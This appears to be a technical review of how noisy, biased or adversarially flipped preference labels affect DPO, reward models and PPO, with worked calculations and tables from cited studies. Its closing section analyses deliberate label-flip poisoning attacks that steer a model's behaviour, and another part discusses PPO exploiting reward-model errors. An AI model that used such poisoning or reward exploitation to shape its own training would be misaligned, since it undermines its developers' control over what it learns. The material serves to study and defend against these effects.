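Random errors by a judge shrink a measured loss in the same way that flipped labels shrink a preference. If the judge picks the wrong answer with probability $j$, a true win rate $w$ appears as

$$w_{\text{observed}} = j + (1-2j)\,w.$$

If GPT-4o-mini judged 20% of the UltraFeedback comparisons wrongly at random, Llama 3.2's measured win rates of 60.3% and 57.0% would correspond to true win rates of 67.2% and 61.7%, and the loss would be 5.5 percentage points instead of 3.3. Such errors are likely when two answers are nearly tied, because the judge has to choose one. The error rate can't have been that high on Anthropic HH, where a model's measured win rate was 84.5%, because a judge that is randomly wrong more than 15.5% of the time could not produce a win rate that high.

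When a reward model is the judge, even a tiny difference in score counts as a full win. *PLC-DPO* checks its reward model, which Luo and colleagues also used, against Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge. Both judges compared Qwen2.5 7B models trained with corrected losses against plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the reward model scored the full set, while Claude judged 200 samples. On Vicuna, both judged 80 answers.

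| Corrected loss | AlpacaEval 2, reward model | AlpacaEval 2, Claude | Vicuna, reward model | Vicuna, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 48.8 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 48.8 |
| γ-PO | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
| ROPO | 58.9 | 56.5 | 71.9 | 55.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 61.4 | 56.8 | 76.9 | 61.3 |

The two judges, Claude and the reward model, both rank ROPO and PLC-DPO highest but differ on the size of their advantage. Claude's margins over a 50% win rate were between 23% and 73% of the reward model's, and about half on average. With 80 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of over 5 percentage points, so these ratios are imprecise. The models also trained on unflipped labels, and the check doesn't establish which judge is closer to human opinion.

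Applying those ratios to Qwen's converted one-epoch loss of 13 points gives between 3 and 9 points, compared with Llama's 3.4. The choice of judge could explain most or all of the remaining gap, assuming that GPT-4o-mini behaves like Claude and that losses shrink in the same proportion as gains. Running both judges on both sets of answers would show how much of the gap it explains.

A preference for long answers can also distort the measured loss. If the chosen answer is the longer one in 60% of a dataset's pairs, flipping 30% of the labels at random reduces that share to 54%, so DPO trains the model less strongly to write long answers. A judge that favours length will rate the shorter answers lower even where the content is just as good, and will report a larger loss than a judge without that bias.

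Reward accuracy can be measured without a judge, but it may not reveal the harm caused by noise, as Luo and colleagues' results showed. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports the same divergence for a version of DPO that adjusts the margin to the strength of each preference. As label noise increased, its win rate fell while its test accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because the noise kept it from overfitting weak preferences.

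Chance differences between training runs can also produce an apparent loss of several points. In *PLC-DPO*, three DPO runs on the same unflipped labels averaged 46.9% against a fixed DPO model on UltraFeedback, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and 41.3% on the 80 Vicuna prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.8. One run on unflipped labels can therefore lose to another by more than Llama 3.2 lost with 30% of labels flipped. Luo and colleagues averaged results over three seeds of the opponent model, so the 15.5 points they measured are well outside this range.

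### What a comparable measurement should report

The most useful single figure is the win rate against a model trained on clean labels, averaged over several training runs on each side. Studies should also report the starting model's win rate against the same opponent, so that readers can work out how much of the gain from preference training the flipped labels removed.

The flip rate should be reported with an estimate of the noise already in the dataset, preferably the share of original labels that the judge disagrees with. Injected and total noise should be in separate columns.

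Results from several checkpoints would distinguish slower learning from memorisation. To interpret them, readers need to know the number of updates, batch size, learning-rate schedule and $\beta$, and whether the team retuned these settings for each flip rate or kept those that worked best on clean labels.

A study should report how its judge treats ties, how often the judge agrees with people, and the average answer length at each flip rate. Running a second judge of a different type on a few hundred of the same answers would show how much the measured loss depends on the choice of judge.

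## Reward models and PPO trained on noisy labels

In RLHF, wrong labels affect the language model only through the reward model, which may average out many of the errors. But PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, including answers that the reward model overrates. Experiments have found both effects. Reward models tend to lose accuracy slowly as the flip rate rises, but in one PPO experiment, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the win rate by 26 points. That is a larger drop than DPO showed in any measurement above at flip rates up to 40%.

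### From a flipped label to an overrated answer

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, prove that random flips distort a reward model exactly as they distort DPO, so a true difference of 2.20 between two answers again shrinks to 1.05 at 20% flips. On paper, one can undo this afterwards. A fitted difference $d$ corresponds to a true difference of

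$$\log\frac{e^{d}-a}{1-a\,e^{d}}, \qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

When 20% of labels are flipped, $a$ is 0.25, and the formula turns a score difference of 1.05 back into 2.20. But it corrects only the difference between two answers, and PPO needs a score for each new answer. The corrected differences also don't add up consistently. Two successive differences of 0.5 become 0.87 each, or 1.73 together, while a single difference of 1.0 becomes 2.04. PPO therefore uses the distorted scores unless developers train the reward model with a corrected loss, as Wang and colleagues propose.

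Shrinkage alone would keep the PPO policy closer to the reference model, because it acts like a larger $\beta$. But many implementations rescale rewards to a fixed spread, which cancels this effect and enlarges the reward model's errors along with the signal. The standard form of GRPO, an alternative to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt, rescales rewards separately for each prompt.

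Those errors matter because of over-optimisation, where training keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers stop improving or get worse by the true standard. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual way to study it. A large gold reward model labels the pairs, a smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and researchers track the gold score while PPO trains on the proxy's score. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the gold model stands in for people and the proxy for a real reward model.

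Over-optimisation can occur without injected noise. In an experiment from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the proxy score rose throughout PPO training, but people judged the model to have improved after 79 steps and to have become much worse by step 158.

A simple calculation illustrates the effect of flips. Suppose the quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is that quality times $1-2\varepsilon$, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Flips shrink the signal but not the error. For each prompt, the developer samples 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling). The table gives the average score and true quality of the kept answer, both relative to an average answer.

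| Flip rate | Reward accuracy | Score of the kept answer | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 82% | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 78% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 71% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 62% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.0 |

When 50% of the labels are flipped, the selection is random, but the reward model still scores the kept answer 1.2 above average. A developer who watches only this score would see progress at every flip rate.

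This is a mild case because independent errors never make the kept answer worse than average. PPO, however, can make the model worse because it moves it towards text unlike the reward model's training data, where many answers may share the same error.

The reward model may also protect the language model from noisy labels. A DPO step on a flipped pair makes the bad answer in that pair more likely. A reward model that memorises the same pair will overrate that answer and similar ones, but PPO trains only on answers that the current language model writes, and those may never resemble it. Memorised mistakes could therefore do little harm, and most of the damage would come from mistakes that the reward model generalises.

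### Reward accuracy at different flip rates

In Nishimori and colleagues' test with handwritten digits, reward accuracy fell from 89.8% with clean labels to 58.3% with 40% of labels flipped, apparently because the network memorised individual labels over 100 passes through the data. Most of that fall was avoidable. There are only 45 pairings of different digits, so the 10,000 training pairs include about 200 labels for each pairing. If the reward is simply the digit, a majority vote over those labels would get nearly every ordering right even with 30% of them flipped.

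These figures may not carry over to language models. The image network was trained from scratch, so it had to learn what a digit looks like from the same noisy pairs. A pretrained language model already represents much of what separates a good answer from a bad one, so it has less to learn from the labels. Developers also usually train reward models for only one or a few passes over the data, which gives the models less time to memorise wrong labels.

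Reward models built on language models have proved less sensitive, at least in accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five seeds) and Google's Gemma 2 2B (three seeds) on Anthropic HH with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels flipped and reached chance only at 50%. There wasn't much accuracy to lose, however, since even researchers agreed with this dataset's annotators on only 63% of pairs.

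The reward margin, the average difference in score between the chosen and the rejected answer, fell much faster. Wu estimates that it halved when 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. In theory, a reward model fully fitted to unlimited data loses half its margin by the time 25% of labels are flipped, if not sooner. DeBERTa's result is consistent with that. Gemma's suggests that its training stopped some way short of a full fit, or that the estimate is imprecise because it used only three seeds.

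Flipping labels also raised the correlation between a reward model's score and the length of the answer, from 0.16 with unflipped labels to 0.39 at 50% flips. Labels carry no information at 50% flips, yet the reward model trained on them still scored answers partly by length. PPO can exploit this kind of error far more easily than thousands of unrelated errors, because the language model only has to learn to write longer answers.

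*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a larger reward model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HelpSteer2, a dataset with graded preferences. The model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 84.3% without injected noise, 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and 53.2% when all of them were. A random label is right about half the time, so randomizing a quarter of the labels does roughly as much damage as flipping 12% of them. The paper used a loss function designed for graded labels instead of the standard Bradley-Terry loss, so the 4-point drop is only indirect evidence about ordinary reward models.

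### PerpCorrect's accuracy figures for DPO and PPO

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) report the widest gap between the two methods in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*. They trained Llama 2 7B on 12,066 pairs from Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic HH, and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Their tables contain no result for unflipped labels.

They also tested two kinds of correction. One is the rDPO loss, which works for reward models as well. The other is their own method, PerpCorrect, which finds suspicious labels and flips them back:

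1. It trains a copy of the language model on a small set of pairs with clean labels, about 50 of them.
2. For every noisy pair, it compares the perplexity of the two answers, a measure of how unlikely the copy finds each text. A wrongly chosen answer tends to have the higher perplexity.
3. It adds the most clear-cut pairs to the copy's training data, with corrected labels where needed, and repeats the comparison.
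4. It reverses the labels on the pairs that still look wrong, and ordinary training then uses the repaired dataset.

The table shows what the paper calls reward accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| DPO, rDPO loss | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
| DPO, PerpCorrect | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| "PPO" | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
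| "PPO", rDPO loss | 95.9 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 90.6 |
| "PPO", PerpCorrect | 96.4 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 93.2 |

As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%, plain DPO lost 39 points and plain PPO lost 10. Phi-2 lost almost as much under DPO, falling from 93.2% to 55.0%. The PPO results measure only how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher in test pairs. They don't measure the language model that PPO then trains, so they don't show that PPO is far more robust than DPO.

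The DPO rows are ambiguous because the paper's text defines them as the win rate of the model's own answers against the dataset's chosen answers, while the tables label them reward accuracy. A win rate of 53.2% would mean that the model still wrote answers about as good as the chosen ones, but an accuracy of 53.2% would mean that it could barely tell good answers from bad. Either way, the two sets of rows do not compare language models trained by DPO and PPO.

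If the DPO figures are accuracies, they look like memorisation. A model that judged each new pair by copying one stored label could reach at most 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% at the four flip rates, and plain DPO was within 3 points of that for the first three and well below it at 40%. The training setup may be the cause, since Kong and colleagues used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, 30 times that of Luo and colleagues, whose model lost only 1.4 points of accuracy at 30% flips. The reward model had the same learning rate as plain DPO and didn't collapse. This is weak evidence that reward models are better at averaging out errors, because the same learning rate can be aggressive for one loss and moderate for another.

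The PerpCorrect results also show that much of the performance plain DPO lost to noise was recoverable. With 40% of the labels flipped, PerpCorrect raised DPO to 81.4% using only 10 clean pairs and to 95.4% using 50. The flipped dataset still contained nearly all the information needed to rank the answers, but plain DPO did not use it all.

### PPO with a noisy reward model

Wu tested the noisy reward models with best-of-N, which selects answers without training the language model. Gemma 3n E4B generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on unflipped labels evaluated the answer to which each reward model gave its highest score. The gain from selection shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model's own score still rose as the number of answers grew, as in the calculation above. The test couldn't detect faults that the reward model trained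 on unflipped labels shared with the noisy ones.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), PPO exploited the errors of reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters more than best-of-N did, even without injected noise. With 25% label noise, over-optimisation became more severe in most of the gold scores. The gold score did not decline significantly when the reward model had extra regularisation to limit how far training changes its internal representations. In the experiments on behaviour-supported regularisation, training reward models with 1.1 billion parameters on data with 15% label noise lowered the gold score of every reinforcement learning method tested, including ordinary PPO.

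The largest measured loss comes from *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which ran PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The trained language model's win rate was 74.3% with clean labels and 48.7% with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Both win rates are presumably against a common opponent, since they add up to more than 100%. Converting them with log-odds gives the noisy version a win rate of only about 25% against the clean one, compared with 34.5% for Luo and colleagues' DPO model at the same flip rate. If the common opponent was the model before PPO, the flips removed the entire benefit of training.

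With the noisy reward model, the gold score declined late in training, and the language model moved further from the reference model than it did with the clean reward model. Shrunken rewards should have kept it closer, so something else must have caused the loss in gold score, most likely reward model errors that PPO could exploit. Stopping earlier would probably have avoided part of that loss.

Many experiments on over-optimisation deliberately exaggerate the problem. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) followed earlier work in setting the KL penalty to zero to produce the most severe case. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also ran PPO without the penalty, and found training more stable when the reward model suppressed incorrect and ambiguous preferences. A developer who keeps the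 penalty and checks the answers with an independent judge should see less harm from over-optimisation than these experiments suggest.

### The film-review experiment

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used both methods to train language models on the same noisy data. The models had to continue a film review from its first 20 tokens and make it positive. The researchers started with GPT-2 Large, an older model with 774 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on IMDb reviews. It generated four continuations for each opening, which gave six pairs, and a sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model. The researchers dropped pairs with similar rewards (a difference of less than 0.1) and trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped.

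DPO ran for 1,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step. For PPO, the reward model also trained for 1,000 steps, and reinforcement learning then made one pass over the training set. The table gives the mean reward of the finished reviews, on a scale from 0 to 1. Label smoothing is called cDPO when applied to DPO, and the corrected loss is the one used in rDPO.

| Training | Clean labels | 40% flips | 40% flips, label smoothing | 40% flips, corrected loss |
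|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO, 200 steps | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| DPO, 400 steps | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| DPO, 600 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| DPO, 800 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| DPO, 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The standard deviations show that almost every review scored close to 0 or 1. The mean of 0.78 after PPO therefore implies that about 22% of the reviews were negative, compared with 12% after the full DPO run and 1% with clean labels.

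By the final step, DPO had lost 11 points and PPO had lost 21. But the DPO model's mean reward fell from 0.93 to 0.72 and rose back to 0.88 within the first 600 steps, a swing twice as large as the final gap between the methods. If the researchers had stopped at step 400, DPO would have looked worse than PPO. The PPO result comes from a single point in training, so a similar swing could have gone unrecorded.

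Label smoothing raised PPO's result by 9 points and lowered DPO's by 5 at the final step. A possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that smoothing stopped the reward model from memorising flipped labels but also shrank its scores. Smaller scores needn't hurt PPO, as long as the ranking is right and the KL penalty isn't too strong. In DPO, the shrinkage affects the language model directly.

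The corrected loss function recovered all of the performance that DPO had lost to noise and about three quarters of what PPO had lost. PPO's remaining 5-point gap could come from PPO exploiting errors that the correction left in the reward model, or from chance in one training run. The task is also very easy. A model trained on clean labels gets nearly the highest possible reward, and the reward depends on one simple property of the text, which a reward model can learn from far fewer examples than it would need to learn helpfulness.

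### Whether PPO or DPO loses more

The evidence doesn't settle whether PPO or DPO handles noisy labels better. The film-review experiment favours DPO, but the ranking depends on the training step, and PPO has more settings to tune. PerpCorrect's figures favour PPO, but they cover only the reward model, not a policy trained with it. PPO lost 26 points in *Two Minds Better Than One*, more than the 2 to 16 points that DPO lost at 30% random flips in the experiments above. However, the data, models and judges differ, and PPO's decline came late in a run that a developer could have stopped earlier.

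Theory doesn't settle whether PPO or DPO handles noisy labels better either. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, both would reach the same model from the same flipped labels, so any difference must come from finite data and from how each method trains. The reward model can average out some label errors, but PPO can exploit the remaining ones as it samples new answers. DPO can also over-optimise, even though it doesn't sample new answers. *RePO* (2025) reports over-optimisation with a loss similar to DPO's, where win rates rose and then fell as the researchers filtered out more of the training pairs.

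A fair test would start PPO and DPO from the same model, give them the same flipped pairs and tune each separately. It would then compare the trained language models at matched distances from the reference model, so that neither method had trained further. Until someone runs this test, a developer can't infer how much noise hurts PPO from how much it hurts DPO, and high reward model accuracy doesn't guarantee that PPO will produce a good model.

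## Errors that follow a pattern

In most of the experiments so far, every label had the same chance of being wrong. Random errors like these weaken the preference that DPO learns. Annotators' real mistakes often have a cause, such as a liking for long answers, and a model can also learn that bias along with the preference. Collecting more labels from the same annotators won't remove it.

### A taste for longer answers

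Suppose annotators should judge only accuracy but also favor longer answers. Each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and their lengths differ by 100 words. The right answer is longer in half of the pairs. Annotators mislabel 4% of the pairs in which the right answer is longer and 36% of those in which it is shorter, so 20% of all labels are wrong.

Let the model score an answer with two weights, $a$ for being right and $b$ for every 100 words of length. With unlimited data, DPO matches the log-odds of the labels in both groups:

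$$a + b = \log\frac{0.96}{0.04} = 3.18, \qquad a - b = \log\frac{0.64}{0.36} = 0.58.$$

The solution is $a = 1.88$ and $b = 1.30$. Random flips at the same 20% rate would give $a = 1.39$ and $b = 0$. The table shows the resulting margins in favour of the right answer, except in the last row, which shows the margin in favour of the longer one.

| Pair | 20% random flips | 20% errors from length bias |
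|---|---|---|
| Right answer 100 words longer | 1.39 | 3.18 |
| Right answer 100 words shorter | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| Right answer 200 words shorter | 1.39 | −0.73 |
| Both right, one 100 words longer | 0 | 1.30 |

On pairs like those in the training data, the biased model ranks every right answer first, so its reward accuracy is perfect. On other pairs, it ranks a wrong answer above a right one if the wrong answer is more than 144 words longer. Between two right answers to which the reference model assigns equal probability, a fully trained model with $\beta = 0.1$ nearly always gives the longer one. A larger dataset would only bring the estimate of $b$ closer to 1.30.

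The two kinds of error already differ in the first training step. Write $v$ for the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one, and let $f$ be 1 for a flipped pair and 0 otherwise. All pairs start with a weight of 0.5, so the average push on the weights is proportional to

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[v] - \mathbb{E}[f v].$$

With random flips, $\mathbb{E}[fv]$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[v]$, so the push shrinks without changing direction, as in Im and Li's analysis. In the example, random flips leave a push of 0.30 towards accuracy and none towards length. The length-biased labels also leave 0.30 towards accuracy, but add a push of 0.16 towards length.

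A correction that assumes one flip rate for all pairs makes this worse. Given the true overall rate of 20%, rDPO has a target preference probability of 1.27 where the right answer is longer. That is above 1, so the margin there grows without limit. Where the right answer is shorter, the margin settles at about 1.01. One margin can keep growing while the other stays fixed only if the weight on length grows along with the weight on accuracy.

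### Simulated flips along an irrelevant feature

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo and colleagues compared random label flips with patterned ones in simulations that used logistic regression as a stand-in for DPO. The patterned flips depended on a feature that did not affect the true preference, and each standard deviation increase in that feature made a flip about seven times as likely. The table shows averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The angle is the error in the direction of the learned preference, in radians, and the relative error also counts weights that are too small.

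| Labels | Angle | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, random-flip design | 0.150 | 0.162 |
| Random flips | 0.383 | 0.632 |
| Correct labels, feature-dependent design | 0.153 | 0.167 |
| Feature-dependent flips | 0.591 | 0.666 |

The direction was off by 9 degrees with correct labels, 22 degrees with random flips and 34 degrees with feature-dependent flips. The relative error hardly differs between the two kinds of flip, because most of it is shrinkage, which both cause. Someone who looked only at relative error would conclude that the type of noise made little difference.

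With feature-dependent flips, the angle grew from 16 degrees at a 10% flip rate to 24 at 20%, 37 at 30% and 58 at 40%.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the random flips were tested with normally distributed features and the feature-dependent flips with skewed ones. Skewed features did no harm when the labels were correct, but they might when combined with random flips, because the argument that random flips don't change the direction relies on symmetric features.

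When Luo and colleagues used normally distributed features for the feature-dependent flips too, the damage looked like that of random flips. These flips were more likely when the first answer in a pair had a lot of the irrelevant feature. Because the features were symmetric, the wrongly preferred answer had more of the feature as often as it had less. This design resembles an annotator who gets careless with certain pairs. An annotator who prefers longer answers is a worse case, because every error caused by that preference favours the longer answer.

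The paper also describes an extreme case, in which annotators follow a different standard and their labels are wrong exactly where that standard disagrees with the true one. DPO then learns the annotators' standard. If the features are spread evenly in all directions and 20% of the labels are wrong, the learned direction is 36 degrees away from the true one, and adding more labels does not reduce this error.

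Corrected losses reduced shrinkage much more than they reduced errors in direction. Under random flips, the paper's own method, RW-DPO, removed about half of the relative error the flips added. Under feature-dependent flips, it lowered the angle only from 0.591 to 0.566, which closed about 6% of the gap to the result with correct labels. When 40% of labels were flipped, no method recovered the direction.

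Errors on easy pairs were easier to correct. When Luo and colleagues flipped 5% or 10% of all labels, choosing only pairs with a true reward difference of at least 3.5, plain DPO's angle nearly doubled, from 0.078 to 0.150. RW-DPO reduced it to 0.092. Wrong labels are easier to detect when one response is clearly better. On a pair with a reward difference of 1, even a detector that knew the true rewards would misjudge 27% of single labels if flipped and correct ones were equally common.

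### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues tested patterned label flips on language models. They used a small logistic model to compute each pair's flip probability from features such as the average length of the two answers and the gap between their lengths. They flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8, and tuned the logistic model until the share of flipped pairs reached the desired rate. The length gap was an absolute value, so the flips didn't favour the longer answer. Every label in the affected region was wrong, even when only 10% of the labels in the whole dataset were.

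They removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar ratings before flipping, and compared the trained model with its supervised starting point. DeepSeek-V3 judged Pythia's answers, and GPT-4o judged the two larger models' answers. The table gives the results for plain DPO as percentages.

| Model and data | Measure | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
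| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Pythia 1B, Golden HH | Accuracy | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| Pythia 1B, Golden HH | Win rate | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | – | – | 73.9 | – | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | – | – | 62.9 | – | 56.1 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Accuracy | – | – | 71.4 | – | 62.1 |
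| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate | – | – | 45.8 | – | 35.4 |

Accuracy on Golden HH fell almost in step with the share of correct labels. This would be expected if the model had learned the flipping rule and applied it to new pairs, but it isn't proof, because memorising individual labels gives much the same curve. Kong and colleagues reported very similar figures for random flips on the same dataset.

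On Golden HH, flipping 10% of the labels took the model from beating its starting point on 87% of prompts to losing on about two thirds. If the flips had affected only the tenth of cases they covered, the win rate could have dropped by at most 10 points, so the damage must have spread to other cases. Xu and colleagues point out that the chosen and rejected answers in this dataset come from distinct distributions. A model that starts to imitate the rejected kind may do so on every prompt.

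Even so, the pattern may not have caused the collapse. rDPO, which treats all pairs alike, reached 82.8% on the same data, and a correction that ignores the pattern would be unlikely to do so well if the pattern were the main problem. Plain DPO may instead have been fragile in this set-up, but the main experiments include no run with random flips that could settle whether the pattern mattered.

On UltraFeedback, Pythia's win rate fell as the flip rate rose to 20%, then rose 8 points at 30%, far more than the choice of 1,000 test prompts would explain. Each flip rate needs its own tuned flipping model, which may pick different kinds of pairs, so the pattern of errors can change along with the rate. At 40%, Pythia could barely tell chosen from rejected answers, yet its win rate was only 2.7 points lower than with no added flips.

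Results for the larger models allow a rough comparison between patterned and random flips. Win rates between models trained with 40% and 20% flips can be estimated by using log-odds to cancel out the opponent. With patterned flips, the 40% Mistral model would win 39% of contests against the 20% model, compared with 43% for the random flips that Liang and colleagues tested on the same dataset. The 40% model would win 43% for Llama 3.1 8B with patterned flips and 48% for the older Llama 2 7B with random flips. Patterned flips look 4 to 5 percentage points more harmful in both comparisons, but the teams also used different recipes, judges and filters.

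Much of the loss was recoverable for a method that could model the pattern. Xu and colleagues' own loss, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair and minimises

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the labelled order. Take the flipped Mercury and Venus pair, with a margin of 2 in favour of Mercury. Plain DPO pushes towards Venus with a weight of 0.88. If FA-DPO estimates a 90% chance that the label is flipped, it pushes towards Mercury with a weight of 0.10.

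With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO kept an accuracy of 98.8% on Golden HH and 70.8% on UltraFeedback. Its flip model used only length features, which were enough because the simulated errors followed a fixed rule that length helped to predict. Such a good description is seldom available for real biases. RW-DPO weights each pair by how strongly the fitted model contradicts the label, without estimating which features make a flip likely. If the initial fit is already biased, the corrected fit can therefore stay close to it.

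### Small models and hurried people as labellers

Another way to get realistic errors is to let an unreliable labeller make them. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used a small language model to supervise a larger one on three tasks: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), database queries (BIRD), and instructions that include some unsafe requests (SaferPaca).

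1. They fine-tuned the small model on half of the correct demonstrations, and it wrote answers for the other half.
2. They fine-tuned the larger model on those unreliable answers.
3. They trained a second copy of the small model to choose between correct answers and worse ones.
4. That copy compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and several rounds of DPO used its choices as labels.

The supervisor had 2 or 7 billion parameters, and the trained model had 7 or 70 billion. In all four combinations of task and model size, supervised fine-tuning produced a model better than its supervisor. DPO then improved that model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

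Errors in the demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, because on GSM8K, DPO improved the same starting model when an oracle with access to the correct solutions chose the better answer. So the comparison labels stopped DPO from helping, either because too many were wrong or because they were wrong in a harmful way.

Ye and colleagues don't report a flip rate for these labels in their main text, and it may have been high. The small model had learned to tell correct solutions from its own weaker attempts, which is a different task from comparing two answers by a stronger model. If its choices were close to random, DPO would have failed even without a pattern in the errors, as it did at 50% noise in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

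Many of the pairs also had no answer that was more correct than the other. A model that solves 36% of problems, roughly the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model here, gives one right and one wrong answer in at most 46% of pairs. In the rest, both are right or both are wrong, so the label can only reflect a preference for something other than correctness. A flip rate doesn't count these labels as errors, but DPO still trains on them.

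After one round of DPO, accuracy on GSM8K was 32% when training used all the comparisons and 36% when it used only the 15% on which the small model was most confident. If the errors had been random, filtering by confidence wouldn't have lowered the error rate, so many of them must have been on pairs where the small model was unsure. Ye and colleagues used this filter in their main runs, and DPO still failed to improve the model, so the remaining labels were either still wrong very often or wrong in a consistent way.

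The values of $\beta$ that worked best are some evidence that the small model's errors were consistent. With oracle labels, a lower $\beta$ gave better results, but with the small model's labels, only a narrow range of fairly high values gave any improvement. Random flips don't usually require a high $\beta$, and Gao and colleagues found no benefit from a larger one. When errors are consistent, however, a high $\beta$ limits how much the model learns from them by keeping it close to the starting model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because nearly random labels would also favour a high $\beta$.

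Using the small model for both the demonstrations and the judge could also have produced shared errors. If the small model tends to mishandle percentages, the larger model learns the mistake from the demonstrations, and the judge may then score it as correct.

Ye and colleagues' alternative to DPO shows that the small model's choices had some value. In iterative label refinement, the supervisor compares each demonstration with a new answer from the larger model, the preferred one goes into the dataset, and training starts over. This improved the model in all four settings, while replacing demonstrations without any comparisons made it worse. But on GSM8K and BIRD, the method compared only answers with different final results, which removes many of the pairs in which neither answer is better. The small model may have made fewer mistakes on the remaining pairs than on the ones used for DPO.

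The result was milder with human labellers, and this time DPO did improve on supervised fine-tuning. Online workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each. They also made 1,000 comparisons for each of two rounds of DPO on the 70-billion-parameter model, with 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. DPO improved the model quickly and then levelled off when $\beta$ was low, and improved it slowly when $\beta$ was high. Ye and colleagues found that these runs most resembled their simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people could still judge these answers fairly well within a minute.

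A simple experiment could separate the effect of the error rate from that of the error pattern. One would measure how often the small model's choices disagree with the oracle's, flip the oracle's labels at random at that rate, and run DPO on both the small model's labels and the flipped ones. If both runs failed, the error rate alone would be enough to explain the failure. Without this comparison, the study shows that DPO can fail on realistic labels, but not which property of the labels was responsible.

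### Labels flipped on purpose

An attacker who can alter some labels produces the most harmful pattern. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study flips chosen to steer the model towards a particular behaviour. They prove most of their results for log-linear models, where a flip shifts a pair's gradient by the same amount, $\beta v$, throughout training.

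Random flips largely cancel out along any feature unrelated to the true preference, but deliberate flips can add up. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, the two answers in each pair differ by one unit in some irrelevant feature, and 1,000 labels are wrong. Random flips would typically produce a net shift of about 32 units along that feature, because random signs add up to roughly the square root of their number. If every flip favoured the feature, the shift would be 1,000 units. With 100 times as many pairs and the same 10% flip rate, the random shift would be a tenth as large relative to the dataset, while the deliberate shift would stay the same relative to it.

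At the same flip rate, the worst set of flips can do far more damage than a typical random set. The theorems of Yang and colleagues bound the damage from any choice of up to $K$ flipped pairs, including random ones, but give no fixed ratio between worst-case and random damage. Their defence removes or downweights the pairs whose labels could affect training most. It doesn't try to identify the flipped pairs, so it also removes or downweights correct ones and can make the model worse if there was no attack.

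If annotators share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, their errors add up just as an attacker's label flips do, although an attacker can choose the flips more precisely.

### Why the type of noise made no difference at Google

Gao and colleagues found that the type of noise didn't matter. That is compatible with these results, because none of their simulated labellers was biased towards anything irrelevant. The labellers' mistakes were random or fell mostly on close calls, and both kinds mainly weaken the signal of the true preference.

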